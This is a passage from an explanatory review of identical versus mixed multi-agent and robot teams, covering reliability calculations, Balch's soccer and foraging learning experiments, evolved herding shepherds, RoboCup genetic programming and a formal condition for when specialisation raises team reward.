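# Homogeneous and heterogeneous agent teams: trade-offs in robustness, adaptability and control

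## Identical and mixed teams: the terms and the claimed trade-off

A multi-agent system is a group of agents, such as robots, simulated soccer players or computer programs, that act in a shared environment. Many of the newest are language-model agents, programs in which a large language model (the technology behind chatbots) chooses the actions. The builder of a team has to decide whether its members should be alike. In a homogeneous team, all members have the same equipment and follow the same decision rule. In a heterogeneous team, at least one member differs from the others in equipment, decision rule or underlying model.

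Since the 1990s, roboticists have argued over whether to use identical or mixed teams, and for much of that time identical teams were the default. Dorigo and Floreano (2013) complained of an "almost universal insistence on homogeneous system components" in swarm robotics, the field that builds large groups of simple robots, and thought it was one of the things holding the field back. In the usual account of the trade-off, mixed teams do more with fewer agents and adjust faster but break when one specialist fails, while identical teams have redundancy and are easier to understand and direct.

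Parts of that summary hold up, but others depend on how the team's members differ and what kind of failure occurs, and the word "heterogeneous" is too broad to specify either. Twu, Mostofi and Egerstedt, in *A Measure of Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, pointed out that researchers had no agreed definition of the term and no agreed way to tell which of two teams is more heterogeneous.

### Bodies, rules and observations

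Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning*, sort mixed teams by how their agents differ. Physical heterogeneity is a difference in bodies, sensors or other hardware. Their example is a small drone that can fly and move aggressively but probably has a shorter battery life than a big, slow ground robot. Behavioural heterogeneity is a difference in decision rules, so two agents given the same observation may act differently. They give the example of two physically identical drones monitoring a site, where one surveys from far away and directs the other to areas that need a closer look. Either kind can occur without the other. For example, a drone and a ground robot can share a behavioural model despite their different hardware.

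The distinction matters when a team needs to replace a member. In *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms*, a review of air, ground and sea vehicles, Joshi, Chu and colleagues (2026) note that only another fast drone can replace a damaged one. When all the hardware is the same, any spare will do, because software assigns the role.

A policy, π, is the rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. In a team with one policy, an agent that observes o₁ does π(o₁) and an agent that observes o₂ does π(o₂), so the two may act differently when their observations differ. For example, if ten identical robots in a car park all follow the rule "drive to the nearest piece of litter and pick it up", they will soon scatter, some driving and some lifting, and an observer could mistake them for specialists. But any robot put in another's place would do what the other was doing.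 A behaviourally mixed team has at least two policies, π₁ and π₂, with π₁(o) ≠ π₂(o) for at least one observation o. Lewis, Goldingay and Nallur (2015), in *It's good to be different*, draw a related distinction between heterogeneity, which is difference between agents, and "dynamics", which is diversity over time.

Most research on cooperative teams that learn by trial and error uses parameter sharing, in which all agents use a single policy network. This speeds up training because every agent's experience improves the same network, but it also rules out some useful behaviour. For example, two robots that meet head-on at a doorway may see mirror images of the same scene, and a shared policy with no randomness then makes both wait or both go. The common remedy is to add each agent's number to its observation, so that the network can learn to let agent 1 through first. Bettini and colleagues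 call this "apparent" heterogeneity, because the team still has only one policy. In their experiments, it was less robust to noise than using policies that actually differed.

### The argument in four claims

The most common claim for mixed teams is that they can handle more kinds of task with fewer agents. A generalist is an agent that can do all of the team's tasks, and a specialist is one that can do, or is suited to, only some of them. *Robust Task Scheduling for Heterogeneous Robot Teams under Capability Uncertainty* (2021) gives the standard argument that design rules and the power of sensors and motors limit even the most competent robot, so no single machine can do everything, while a team of less powerful robots can manage complex tasks because their different functions complement each other. *Self-Organised Task Differentiation in Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Groups of Autonomous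 Agents* adds that designers can use fewer sensors and actuators by spreading the necessary capabilities over different agents. In *Heterogeneity in Multi-Robot Environmental Monitoring for Resolving Time-Conflicting Tasks*, York, Madin and colleagues (2025) found a similar saving in simulated patrols, where teams with signal sensors on half their robots performed comparably to fully equipped ones, at least with the search method that best balanced patrolling against searching.

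Proponents also hold that mixed teams adapt faster. Adaptability is how well and how fast a team regains performance by changing its behaviour after a disturbance. Zakir, Salahshour and colleagues (2024) simulated swarms that had to agree on the best of several options while the options' quality changed. Robots following a majority rule used the opinions of all their neighbours, while those following a voter rule used the opinion of just one. Majority-rule swarms typically decide faster when nothing changes, but adding some voter-rule robots could help them respond better to changes. This is probably because a robot surrounded by agreement is unlikely to find a majority for anything new, whereas a robot that listens to one neighbour sometimes picks up the dissenting view.

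The drawback of mixed teams is fragility. Robustness is how much performance a team keeps when a member fails or conditions are disturbed, before the team changes its behaviour. (Prorok, Malencia and colleagues (2021) use the word similarly in *Beyond Robustness*, and reserve "resilience" for systems that reorganise themselves to cope with a shock nobody modelled.) In *Heterogeneity in the Coevolved Behaviors of Mobile Robots*, Potter, Meeden and Schultz credit identical teams with one clear advantage, "built-in redundancy", because the rest of the team can still succeed if a member fails. Joshi and colleagues similarly say that a uniform swarm that loses an agent covers less ground or works more slowly but can still do the same kinds of task, while a mixed swarm that loses a specialist may no longer be able to do some kinds of task at all.

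The remaining claim is that identical teams are easier to understand and control. *Contribution à l'Optimisation d'un Comportement Collectif pour un Groupe de Robots Autonomes* (2023) notes that identical robots are interchangeable, so any of them can take any task, while a mixed team needs a decision mechanism that matches tasks to robot types. Antonic, Zakir and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Robustness of Heterogeneous Decision-Makers Against Stubborn Individuals*, warn that small behavioural differences between robots, even unintended ones such as unequal motor errors, can produce large changes in the swarm's behaviour that are often hard to foresee. Joshi and colleagues add that most work on mission planning assumes uniform drones, and that control laws for aircraft may not suit ground or underwater vehicles.

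Controllability here means how easily people can predict, check and direct a team. Control theorists use the word for a mathematical property, which is whether an outside input can bring the group to any chosen state. A team could do well on one and badly on the other, so evidence about one does not apply to the other.

Uniform teams can be fragile too, which those who call mixed teams fragile often pass over. Joshi and colleagues, who say that a mixed swarm can lose a capability when it loses a single robot, also call uniform swarms brittle. They grant that uniform swarms are easier to coordinate and model, but if all the agents have the same bodies and behaviour, a condition that disables one will probably disable the others in the same way. Ayanian (2018), in *DART*, makes the same complaint about software. Multi-robot researchers normally make simplifying assumptions, find the best controller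 under them and install it on every robot. If the real environment violates the assumptions, every robot has the same unsuitable controller, and "it is possible that all of them will fail."

These two kinds of brittleness are compatible because they concern different events. One is the breakdown of a single agent, and the other is correlated failure, in which agents fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. A simple calculation shows how much the difference matters to a designer.

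### Three tasks, with and without a shared flaw

Suppose a team has three tasks, and each agent fails with probability 0.1, independently of the others. A task is covered if at least one working agent can do it. How likely is the team to cover all three tasks?

With three specialists, one per task, every agent has to work, so the probability that all tasks are covered is 0.9³ = 0.729. With six specialists, two per task, a task goes uncovered only if both of its agents fail, which has probability 0.1² = 0.01, so the probability of full coverage is 0.99³ ≈ 0.970. With three identical generalists, half as many agents, the probability is 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999, because any one of them can do all the tasks and coverage is lost only if all three fail.

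So far this is the usual argument for redundancy. Suppose each design also has a 0.05 chance of containing a flaw that disables every agent built to it, and that flaws in different designs are independent. The six specialists use three designs, all of which must be sound, so the probability that their team works falls to 0.95³ × 0.970 ≈ 0.832. The identical generalists depend on a single design, so theirs falls to 0.95 × 0.999 ≈ 0.949. If the three generalists have different designs, each works with probability 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 and fails with probability 0.145. All three fail with probability 0.145³ ≈ 0.003, so the team works with probability 0.997.

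| Team | Designs | Independent failures only | With possible design flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists, one per task | 3 | 0.729 | 0.625 |
| Six specialists, two identical ones per task | 3 | 0.970 | 0.832 |
| Six specialists, two different designs per task | 6 | 0.970 | 0.938 |
| Three identical generalists | 1 | 0.999 | 0.949 |
| Three generalists of different design | 3 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

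The best and worst teams in the right-hand column are both heterogeneous. The three specialists are an example of complementary specialisation, in which each member supplies something the others lack, so all are needed. The three different generalists are an example of diverse redundancy, in which members do the same job by different means and any one can replace another. An extra design gives a complementary team one more thing that has to go right, but gives a redundant team one more chance of having something that works. Whether heterogeneity makes a team robust therefore depends on which of these kinds it is.

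A team of identical generalists cannot get above 0.95 however many copies it adds, because extra copies do not protect against a flaw they all share. For specialists in three designs, the ceiling is 0.95³, or about 0.857.

Prorok and colleagues define collaboration for the complementary case, where robots have different abilities. In their definition, performance is a step function that becomes satisfactory only once all the capabilities are present. Their example is a forest search in which aerial vehicles map large areas and ground vehicles collect close-up views or retrieve the targets.

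Joshi and colleagues report an example of diverse redundancy from the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition. Dust in the tunnels degraded the cameras but left the lidar (laser ranging) largely intact, so teams that carried both completed tasks that camera-only teams failed. Ayanian cites a route-planning case in which sending every robot along the safest known path through dangerous ground is a poor idea, because a single trap can catch all of them.

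Ayanian also observes that research on teams whose members have different bodies had not significantly improved robustness, and points out that designers developed the controllers for those teams under one common set of assumptions. Members with different bodies can therefore still share a software flaw.

Teams can combine the two forms. *MOSAIC* (2026), an architecture for coordinating mixed robot teams, requires at least two distinct robots for each role and lets one robot hold several roles. This arrangement roughly matches the six-specialist rows. Whether such a team is closer to 0.832 or 0.938 depends on whether the two robots in a role have the same weaknesses.

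The example leaves out cost, speed and quality of work. A lone surviving generalist has to do three jobs in turn, and it may do each worse than a specialist would. The example also assumes that the surviving agents coordinate without effort, although different designs may need different controllers and ways of communicating. Finally, it counts a team as successful only if it covers all three tasks. Three specialists cover 2.7 tasks on average when failures are independent, which would be acceptable for many purposes.

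### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A comparison of identical and mixed teams should use the same number of agents in each, but published comparisons do not always do so. In one demonstration by Joshi and colleagues, a drone with a ground vehicle maps obstacles faster than a drone alone, which compares two robots with one. A comparison also has to separate the effect of variety from the effect of better equipment. In another of their simulations, a swarm in which at least 30 per cent of the drones are faster covers the map sooner than one in which all drones fly at the same speed. The mixed swarm has better aircraft, and a uniform swarm of fast drones would presumably have done better still. Twu and colleagues note that two homogeneous teams, one well equipped and the other not, differ greatly in the range of tasks they can do without differing in heterogeneity at all.

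Teams with the same number of robots can still differ in cost. In the reliability example, a generalist needs equipment for three tasks. Suppose it therefore costs as much as three specialists, so the price of six specialists buys two generalists. If each robot still fails with probability 0.1, the two generalists cover every task with probability 0.99, against 0.970 for the specialists, leaving design flaws aside. But a robot with three sets of equipment has more to go wrong, and the ranking depends on how faults spread inside it. If each set fails with probability 0.1 and any such failure stops the whole robot, a generalist works with probability only 0.729. Two generalists then cover every task with probability 1 − 0.271² ≈ 0.927, which is lower than the specialists' 0.970. If a broken set stops only the task it serves, both teams reach 0.970.

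Stralz, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Driven Co-Design of Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, build this dependence on the budget into their method. They fix the performance a mission requires and search for fleets that achieve it with the least cost, energy and time, choosing the robots and the planning software together. Even a catalogue of three robot types, with at most three robots of each, yields about 2.66 trillion candidate systems. They plot the results as "phase diagrams", which show how the best kind of fleet changes with the coverage required and the resources available, whereas a study that fixes only one budget covers one slice of such a diagram.

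For teams that learn, training time can affect which kind does better. Potter and colleagues recount how Sean Luke evolved both homogeneous and heterogeneous teams for the simulated soccer contest at RoboCup97. The heterogeneous teams had a larger space of possibilities to search and improved much more slowly. The homogeneous teams were ahead by the time of the competition, so Luke entered those, but predicted that the heterogeneous teams might win if evolution ran for long enough. Comparing teams at equal training time can therefore give a different result from comparing them after training has levelled off. Either comparison is legitimate as long as the researcher says which one it is.

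Comparisons of identical and mixed teams should also account for how much communication and computation each team uses. Antonic and colleagues studied swarms choosing between two options while a minority of stubborn robots never changed their opinion. Robots that pool many neighbours' opinions generally resist the stubborn minority better than robots that read one opinion at a time, so robustness alone gives little reason to mix the two. But the pooling robots also process more messages. When the study took this into account, mixed swarms could be more efficient, because a group can perform well without every robot processing so many messages. For language-model agents, the corresponding quantity is computation. A team that makes more calls to a model, or calls a larger one, has an advantage unrelated to its composition.

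Even with all of these held equal, the choice of score can favor one team over another. Joshi and colleagues say that studies of mixed swarms lack standard measures, and propose a resilience index that divides a team's performance under each failure by its performance without failures, then averages the results. Suppose a breakdown reduces one team's output from 10 jobs an hour to 9, and another's from 30 to 18. The slower team scores 0.9 and the faster one 0.6, although the faster team still completes twice as many jobs after the breakdown.

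## Robots that forage, play soccer and herd: one controller or several

In the late 1990s the roboticist Tucker Balch gave several robots the same body and skills, let each one learn on its own, and observed whether they ended up alike. In most other comparisons of identical and mixed teams, a designer builds one of each. *Learning Roles* (Balch, 1997) describes the experiments with simulated soccer players, and later papers describe those with robots that collect objects. Uniform teams did best at collecting and mixed teams at soccer, and researchers have tried to explain why in several later studies.

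### Learning under two kinds of reward

The soccer players competed in teams of four on a walled field, and a game ended once the two teams had scored a combined ten points. Each player had three ready-made skills: moving to the ball, getting behind the ball (between it and the player's own goal), and moving to the back of the field. The player chose a skill based only on whether it was already behind the ball. A policy assigned one skill to each of these two situations, so there were 3 × 3 = 9 possible policies.

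The players made these choices by Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. Each robot keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every situation s and action a. The number estimates how much reward will follow if the robot takes that action in that situation. In soccer the table has six entries, all of them zero at the start. The robot notes its situation and picks a skill, usually the one with the highest entry but sometimes another, so that it gets tried. It then observes the reward r and the new situation s′, and corrects the entry it has just used:

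Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the difference between what the robot got (the reward, plus the best it can expect from the new situation) and what it had expected. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. After many games, the robot chooses the action with the highest entry in its table for its current situation. Because each robot has its own table, the team can become uniform or mixed, whereas parameter sharing forces it to be uniform.

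Balch varied who received the reward. Under the global scheme, every player got +1 when the team scored and −1 when the opponents did. Under the local scheme, only the player nearest the ball got the +1 or the −1. Over a game, the global reward adds up to the goal difference, which Balch also used to measure performance.

### Four forwards or a mixed side

Balch trained ten teams with global rewards and ten with local rewards, for 100 games each, against a fixed team with three forwards and a goalie. The globally rewarded teams won by an average of 6 to 4, even counting games from early in their training, and the locally rewarded teams lost by 4 to 6. All ten locally rewarded teams ended up as four identical forwards, while the globally rewarded teams all ended up with a mix of one forward, one or two goalies, and one or two "mid-backs", which always tried to get behind the ball.

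According to Balch, the local scheme gives no robot a reason to defend. A goalie is often the player nearest the ball when the opponents score but almost never when its own team does, so it is often punished and almost never rewarded. Under the global scheme, the goalie is also rewarded when the forwards score.

This does not quite show that diversity caused the wins, because Balch changed the reward, and diversity and score both changed with it. No team combined the global reward with a single compulsory policy, so nobody knows how well the best uniform team would have done. A closer comparison is between the local teams and their fixed opponents, which used the forward's policy for three players and the goalie's for one. Once fully trained, a local team differed only in having a fourth forward instead of a goalie. Local teams lost on average, which suggests that a goalie was worth more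 than a fourth forward, although some of those losses may date from before the players had settled on a policy.

One drawback of the global scheme was that its players were still changing their policies 0.25 times per game after 100 games, compared with 0.05 under the local scheme. A robot that gets credit for its teammates' actions has noisier evidence about its own choices. In the teams that had not settled, one robot kept switching between goalie and mid-back.

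### Putting a number on diversity

"Mixed" is a crude label for these teams, since three forwards and a goalie are presumably less diverse than four players with four different policies. Balch (2000), in *Hierarchic Social Entropy*, proposed a scale. Sort the robots of a team R into M groups with identical policies, and let pᵢ be the share of robots in group i. The social entropy of the team is

H(R) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, summed over the M groups.

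Balch took the formula from Claude Shannon's information theory, where it gives the average number of bits needed to say which group a randomly picked member belongs to. For three forwards and a goalie, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, so H = −(0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25) = 0.311 + 0.5 = 0.811.

| Team of four | Group shares | Social entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Four forwards | 1 | 0 |
| Three forwards, one goalie | 3/4, 1/4 | 0.811 |
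| Two forwards, two goalies | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 |
| One forward, one goalie, two mid-backs | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Four different policies | 1/4 each | 2 |

Every globally rewarded team scored 1.5, and every locally rewarded one scored 0.

Social entropy ignores how much the groups differ. A robot that behaves differently from its teammates in one rare situation counts as much as one that always does the opposite of what they do. When robots have to handle thousands of situations, almost every robot will differ from every other in some detail, so nearly all teams will get the maximum score.

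Balch therefore added a measure of the difference between two robots, a and b:

D(a, b) = Σ ½ [pₐ(s) + p_b(s)] d(s), summed over all situations s.

Here pₐ(s) is the share of its time that robot a spends in situation s, and d(s) is 1 if the two robots would act differently there and 0 if they would act the same. Two robots that disagree only in situations that take up a tenth of their time have D = 0.1. Next, choose a tolerance h and group robots together whenever every pair in the group differs by h or less. A tolerance of 0 separates robots that differ at all, and a tolerance of 1 puts the whole team in one group. Each tolerance gives its own entropy, H(R, h), and hierarchic social entropy is the total over all of them:

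S(R) = ∫₀¹ H(R, h) dh

Suppose three robots differ from one another by 0.1, and a fourth differs from each of them by 0.6. For tolerances below 0.1 there are four groups, and the entropy is 2. From 0.1 up to 0.6 there are two groups, one with three robots and one with the fourth, and the entropy is 0.811. Above that there is one group, and the entropy is 0. So S = 0.1 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.811 ≈ 0.61. If the fourth robot differed from the others by only 0.2, S would be 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.811 ≈ 0.28, whereas plain social entropy is 2 for both teams. Balch notes that the measure applies only to robots with similar bodies and to fixed policies that involve no chance.

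### Why the foraging results came out the other way

Balch needed the finer measure for foraging, in which robots search an area for objects and carry them to a destination. The objects were red or blue, and each had to go to the bin of its own colour. In *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging*, Balch trained teams of one to eight simulated robots. The robots had six skills and nine yes-or-no perceptions, enough for 512 situations, although some could never occur. Under the local reward scheme, a robot earned credit for its own deliveries, and under the global scheme, every robot earned credit for every delivery. A third scheme, "shaped" reward, also gave a robot credit for steps along the way, such as picking up an object or carrying it towards the right bin.

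The local and shaped schemes produced the best teams. These did not differ significantly in performance from the best team Balch had programmed by hand, which was also uniform. The global scheme produced the worst teams and, when teams had two or more robots, the most diverse ones. Across the learning teams, Balch found a rank correlation of −0.96 between diversity and performance, which means the teams' ranking by diversity was almost the reverse of their ranking by performance.

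In both tasks, local reward made robots more alike and global reward made them less alike. The tasks differed in which reward taught them better, but this difference can be explained without diversity. In foraging, the team's score is the sum of its members' deliveries, so a robot that pursues its own deliveries also helps the team, and it learns from a cleaner signal. In soccer, a robot can raise its own reward by abandoning the defence. The results would look much the same if diversity merely accompanied the global reward and had no effect of its own.

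The starting conditions are another reason for caution. The soccer players all began with the same empty table, so any differences between them arose during training. The foraging robots began with random tables, which made their teams as diverse as possible before training. Some of the diversity that remained under the global reward may have been left over from that start, which would make it a sign of poor learning rather than a cause.

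Experiments with hand-programmed teams avoid both problems and also support uniformity in these foraging tasks. Balch had earlier compared one uniform foraging strategy with two mixed ones, and the uniform one did best. Balch also cites work by Dani Goldberg and Maja Matarić, who tried to reduce interference by giving robots a pecking order for deliveries, or by having one robot make all the final deliveries while the rest dropped their objects at the edge of the home zone. Their uniform teams still did best.

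Balch did not claim to know why the two tasks differ, but suggested that soccer is unavoidably a team activity, while a single robot can forage. On this view a team is more likely to gain from diversity when the task needs several agents. (The next section takes up a theorem that ties the gain to the shape of the reward.)

People who breed controllers by artificial evolution face a choice similar to Balch's when they decide whether to select the best individuals or the best teams. In *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009) evolved both uniform and mixed teams under each rule, using simulated foraging, and found that the best combination depended on how much cooperation the task required. Part of the reason is that all members of a uniform team carry the same genes, so a robot that gives up some of its own score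 to help a teammate puts its genes at no disadvantage. In a mixed team under individual selection, the helper leaves fewer descendants than the robot it helped. Cooperation can therefore be a reason for making robots identical, which complicates Balch's suggestion.

### Shepherds, a sheep and a fox

Potter and colleagues tested Balch's idea directly in 2001 and proposed instead that the need to specialise depends on the number of distinct skills a task requires. They argued that making a task harder, even too hard for one robot, gives no reason to specialise if all the robots still need the same skill.

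In their herding task, one or more simulated shepherds had to drive a sheep, also a robot, into a corral at one end of a pasture that was open at the other end. The sheep followed a fixed program. In the easy version it only avoided obstacles, including shepherds, and in the harder version it also avoided the corral and tried to escape through the open end. Some experiments added a fox, which tried to get close enough to the sheep to kill it.

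A small neural network steered each shepherd. Ten times a second, it received the distance and direction from the sheep to that shepherd, to the nearest other shepherd and to the fox, and it output a point for the shepherd to move toward. Hand-written routines handled driving and collision avoidance. The researchers evolved the network's connection weights. Each generation began with 10 sets of weights, made 100 altered copies, tested all 110 and kept the best 10. Each test consisted of ten herding trials, scored by adding up the sheep's distance from the corral throughout each trial, so lower scores were better.

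The researchers evolved one network for the uniform teams and put a copy in every shepherd. For the mixed teams, they evolved separate populations that never interbred. They tested each network alongside the current best network from the other population, so each population adapted to its partner. They then tested the best controller or set of controllers from ten runs in 500 more trials.

| Task | One shared controller | Separate controllers |
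|---|---|---|
| One shepherd, sheep that only avoids obstacles | 1.000 | n/a |
| One shepherd, sheep that tries to escape | 0.000 | n/a |
| Two shepherds, sheep that tries to escape | 0.996 | 0.992 |
| Three shepherds, sheep that tries to escape, fox | 0.758 | 0.874 |

The figures are the share of trials in which the sheep ended up in the corral. A lone shepherd never corralled the escaping sheep, so the task needs a team. Two shepherds with separate controllers did no better than two with a shared controller, though Balch's reasoning might suggest they would. The shared controller succeeded in 498 trials and the separate ones in 496, and the difference in their scores was not statistically significant. In both cases the two shepherds stood behind the sheep, one slightly to the left and one slightly to the right. Two robots with the same policy can take different positions because each sees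 where the other is.

With the fox, separate controllers succeeded in 437 trials and the shared controller in 379. In the team with separate controllers, the shepherd nearest the fox learned to stay between the fox and the sheep, sometimes turning to face the fox, while still helping to herd. This left the other two free to drive the sheep straight toward the corral. The team with the shared controller mostly herded the sheep away from the fox, which gave the sheep more chances to escape.

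The design of this last experiment favoured specialists. The researchers placed two shepherds behind the sheep and the third between the sheep and the fox, which they say was to encourage specialisation. They also assigned one network in advance to the pair behind the sheep and a second to the robot near the fox. The team had to evolve a way to block the fox, but the setup had already singled out a robot for that role. If the robots had started in random places, the team would also have had to settle which one should block, and might have gained less from having two networks.

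Two networks also contain more adjustable weights than one, 94 against 47, so the mixed team might have won because it had more capacity. To check, the researchers evolved a shared network with 92 weights. It did much worse than the small shared one, with an average final score of 7,918 against 4,614. That makes extra capacity an unlikely explanation for the mixed team's success, at least within 200 generations of evolution. A large shared network might still learn both jobs if evolved for longer, because larger networks take longer to train.

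The results fit the claim about skills but do not establish it. Adding the fox introduced a second skill but also made the task much harder, as the researchers acknowledge. Separate controllers helped there but not with the escaping sheep, which made the task harder without adding a skill. A tougher one-skill task, in which a shared controller succeeded only about three times in four, would have been a better comparison for the fox task. It is also unclear how to count skills. Left and right flanking could count as two, and the researchers presumably count them as one because a single network learned both.

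### The cost of searching for several controllers

Even where a mixed team would be better, it is harder to find than a uniform one. Balch's soccer players had nine possible policies, so there were only nine possible uniform teams of four, but 9⁴ = 6,561 teams in all. Potter and colleagues add that when every robot uses the same controller, each trial provides information about that one controller, whereas with separate controllers the designer has to divide the available computing time between them.

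Sean Luke's entry for the RoboCup97 simulation league shows how serious these drawbacks can be. *Genetic Programming Produced Competitive Soccer Softbot Teams for RoboCup97* describes an attempt to evolve a team's entire strategy, when nearly every other entrant wrote theirs by hand. Genetic programming breeds computer programs by swapping and altering pieces of the most successful ones. Each player needed one program for moving and another for kicking, so a uniform team required 2 programs and a team of eleven individuals required 22. Luke thought 22 was far more than could evolve in the time available, and as a compromise also bred teams with six squads of one or two players each, which required 12.

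The soccer simulator ran in real time, and a full game took ten minutes. Luke estimated that 100,000 five-minute trial games, played one after another, could take up to a year, and suspected that soccer might need many more. To save time, Luke's group ran up to 32 games at once on a supercomputer, shortened each game to between 20 seconds and one minute, and used a final population of only 128 teams. They bred uniform teams and squad teams in parallel, partly to have a team to enter if one kind failed. According to Langdon, who keeps a bibliography of genetic programming, the uniform players that Luke entered won their first two matches 5–2 and 17–0 before losing 6–1 and 16–4.

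Although these uniform players shared one program, they learned to spread out over the field, pass, and defend the goal. The program's building blocks included the direction of the player's own starting position and a test of whether a teammate was closer to the ball, so it could send eleven players to eleven different places. As with the two shepherds, differences in what the robots observed produced some of the variety in behavior that would otherwise require separate controllers. Luke's experience is still only anecdotal evidence about how much search each approach needs, because there were few runs and no one continued them long enough to see whether the squads would catch up.

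*On the Cost of Evolving Task Specialization in Multi-Robot Systems* (Leopardi, Hamann and colleagues, 2026) examines that cost in a foraging task modelled on leafcutter ants. Simulated robots have to bring objects from a source at the top of a slope to a nest beyond the bottom. A generalist makes the whole trip. Alternatively, a "dropper" can push objects onto the slope, where they slide down into a storage area, and a "collector" can carry them from there to the nest. Dividing the job looks attractive because the slope moves the objects part of the way.

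The researchers evolved three controllers of each type and then tested pairs of robots for five minutes with seven objects. Pairs of generalists still delivered more objects than any dropper-collector pair. One reason the researchers give is that a dropper and a collector depend on each other, so the weaker of the two limits what the pair can deliver, whereas a generalist adds to the total whatever its partner does. Another is that a pair of specialists has to find and grasp every object twice, once at each end of the slope, and these were the hard parts of the task.

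The way the specialists trained probably matters too. Each evolved alone in the arena and met its partner only in the final test, whereas the shepherds evolved to suit each other. Two collectors had scored equally well alone, but when paired with the same dropper, one made the best specialist pair and the other made the worst pair of all. The better collector searched the whole storage area, while the other circled at one side and missed objects that landed elsewhere.

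The researchers describe the comparison as one with a fixed evaluation budget, but it is not clear that the budgets were equal. Every controller had 100 generations with a population of 100, but a generalist's trials lasted four simulated minutes and a specialist's lasted one. A run took about ten days for a generalist and two for each specialist, so a dropper and a collector together used about four days of computing. The result shows that separately evolved specialists can fail to work together. It is weaker evidence of what they would achieve with as much computing time as the generalist, and the researchers plan to try larger budgets.

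Leopardi and colleagues cite a 2015 study of the same task, by Eliseo Ferrante and others, that had a different result. Its robots evolved to divide the work on the slope and did not revert to making the whole trip. They had ready-made basic behaviours to build on, so much less had to evolve. They all ran the same controller, so this was a division of labour within a homogeneous team.

### Foraging in a crowd

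The slope experiment is consistent with Balch's finding that foraging suits uniform teams, but Kaminka and Douchan (2025), in *Heterogeneous foraging swarms can be better*, report the opposite for crowded conditions. Their robots all forage the same way and differ only in what they do when they are about to collide. As more robots share a space, they spend more time avoiding each other and less time collecting.

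In one set of experiments, 20 robots fetched and carried goods in a simulated warehouse. When a collision threatened, a robot moved towards the emptiest direction for either 20 or 2,000 milliseconds. The swarm did best when about 30 to 50 per cent of the choices were for the short manoeuvre, and worst when all the robots always made the same choice, short or long. The researchers then tried small physical robots on a tabletop, with manoeuvres of half a second or ten seconds. The best swarm of four robots was uniform and always used the short manoeuvre, while the best swarm of eight was mixed, with about half of the robots settling on each manoeuvre.

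A likely reason is that identical robots can block each other, as two might at a doorway. If both back away for the same length of time, they may well meet again, but if one backs away for longer, the other can pass. Four robots on a table seldom meet, so the longer manoeuvre mostly wastes time.

Kaminka and Douchan call some teams heterogeneous that are homogeneous in the sense used here. In one version of the warehouse experiment, a fixed proportion of the robots always used the short manoeuvre and the rest always used the long one, so the team had two policies. In another version, every robot picked at random at each collision, with the same odds. That team is homogeneous because all its robots follow the same randomised policy. Both versions did best at roughly the same mixture of manoeuvres, which suggests that a good part of the benefit comes from robots acting differently when they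 meet, and that identical robots can get it by choosing at random with the same odds.

Kaminka and Douchan also faced the conflict between local and global reward. In earlier work, each robot had learned to minimise the share of its time that it lost to collisions. This sometimes slowed the whole swarm, because a robot could save itself time by making its neighbours lose more. They instead penalise each robot for the delay it causes, which is the difference between the time the swarm loses with that robot and the time it would lose without it. In principle, this reward reflects a robot's own choices, as local reward does, without encouraging it to act against the team. However, no robot can observe what would have happened without it, so it has to use a rough estimate. The results depended on the estimate and on the learning algorithm, and with ordinary Q-learning in the warehouse, the earlier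 reward based on each robot's own lost time did best.

Kaminka and Douchan note that their conclusion contradicts Balch's, and suggest that his robots had an advantage because they could tell each other where the objects and the home area were. In Balch's description of the learning experiments, though, the robots communicate to share rewards under the global scheme, not locations. The two sets of results may not conflict much. Balch studied whether robots should differ in how they search and deliver, with at most eight of them on a field ten metres square, while Kaminka and Douchan studied whether robots should differ in how they give way, and found that they should once the space was crowded. A foraging team could sensibly use the same search and delivery behaviour for every robot but different ways of giving way.

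If the answer depends this much on the task and the number of robots, a designer may do better to leave the number of robot types open. *SwarmCoDe* (2026) presents an algorithm that evolves the number of types along with the robots' bodies and behaviour, in simulated foraging with swarms of up to 200 robots. The number of types that evolved changed with the structure of the task. When the researchers fixed the number in advance, as Potter and colleagues did with their two networks, the best number differed from one task to the next. It also changed with the budget for building the robots, even for a single task.

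## A mathematical test for when specialists beat identical agents

Balch suspected that diversity helps a team when a task needs several agents, and Potter and colleagues thought it helps when a task needs several skills. Neither suggestion lets a designer work out whether diversity will help before building both kinds of team. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) gives a condition that a designer can check on paper, based on how the team's reward combines its members' efforts.

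### From effort to reward

In a team of N agents with M tasks, agent i spends a share rᵢⱼ of its effort on task j. No share is negative, and each agent's shares add up to 1. The team's plan is a table, A, of these shares, with a row for each agent and a column for each task.

The reward comes from this table in two steps. An inner function, Tⱼ, turns the efforts on task j (column aⱼ of the table) into a score for that task. An outer function, U, turns the M scores into a single reward for the team:

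R(A) = U(T₁(a₁), …, T_M(a_M))

The inner function combines the agents' efforts on one task into a score. If one searcher is enough to find an object, the score is the highest single effort, and if a job needs everybody, it is the lowest. The outer function combines the task scores into the team's reward. The reward is the lowest task score when every task must go well, and the highest when one success is enough. Both functions must treat all agents and all tasks alike, and extra effort must never lower the reward.

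In a homogeneous team every agent divides its effort in the same way, so all the rows of the table are the same. The heterogeneity gain is the best reward a team can earn when the rows may differ, minus the best it can earn when they must match:

ΔR = R_het − R_hom

It cannot be negative, because a team that is free to differ is also free not to.

Suppose two agents each split one unit of effort between two tasks. A task's score is the larger of the two agents' efforts on it, and the team earns the lower of the two task scores. If the agents are identical, both give c to task 1 and 1 − c to task 2, so the scores are c and 1 − c. The lower score is highest at c = 0.5, where the team earns 0.5. If each agent instead gives all its effort to a different task, both scores are 1 and the team earns 1, a gain of 0.5.

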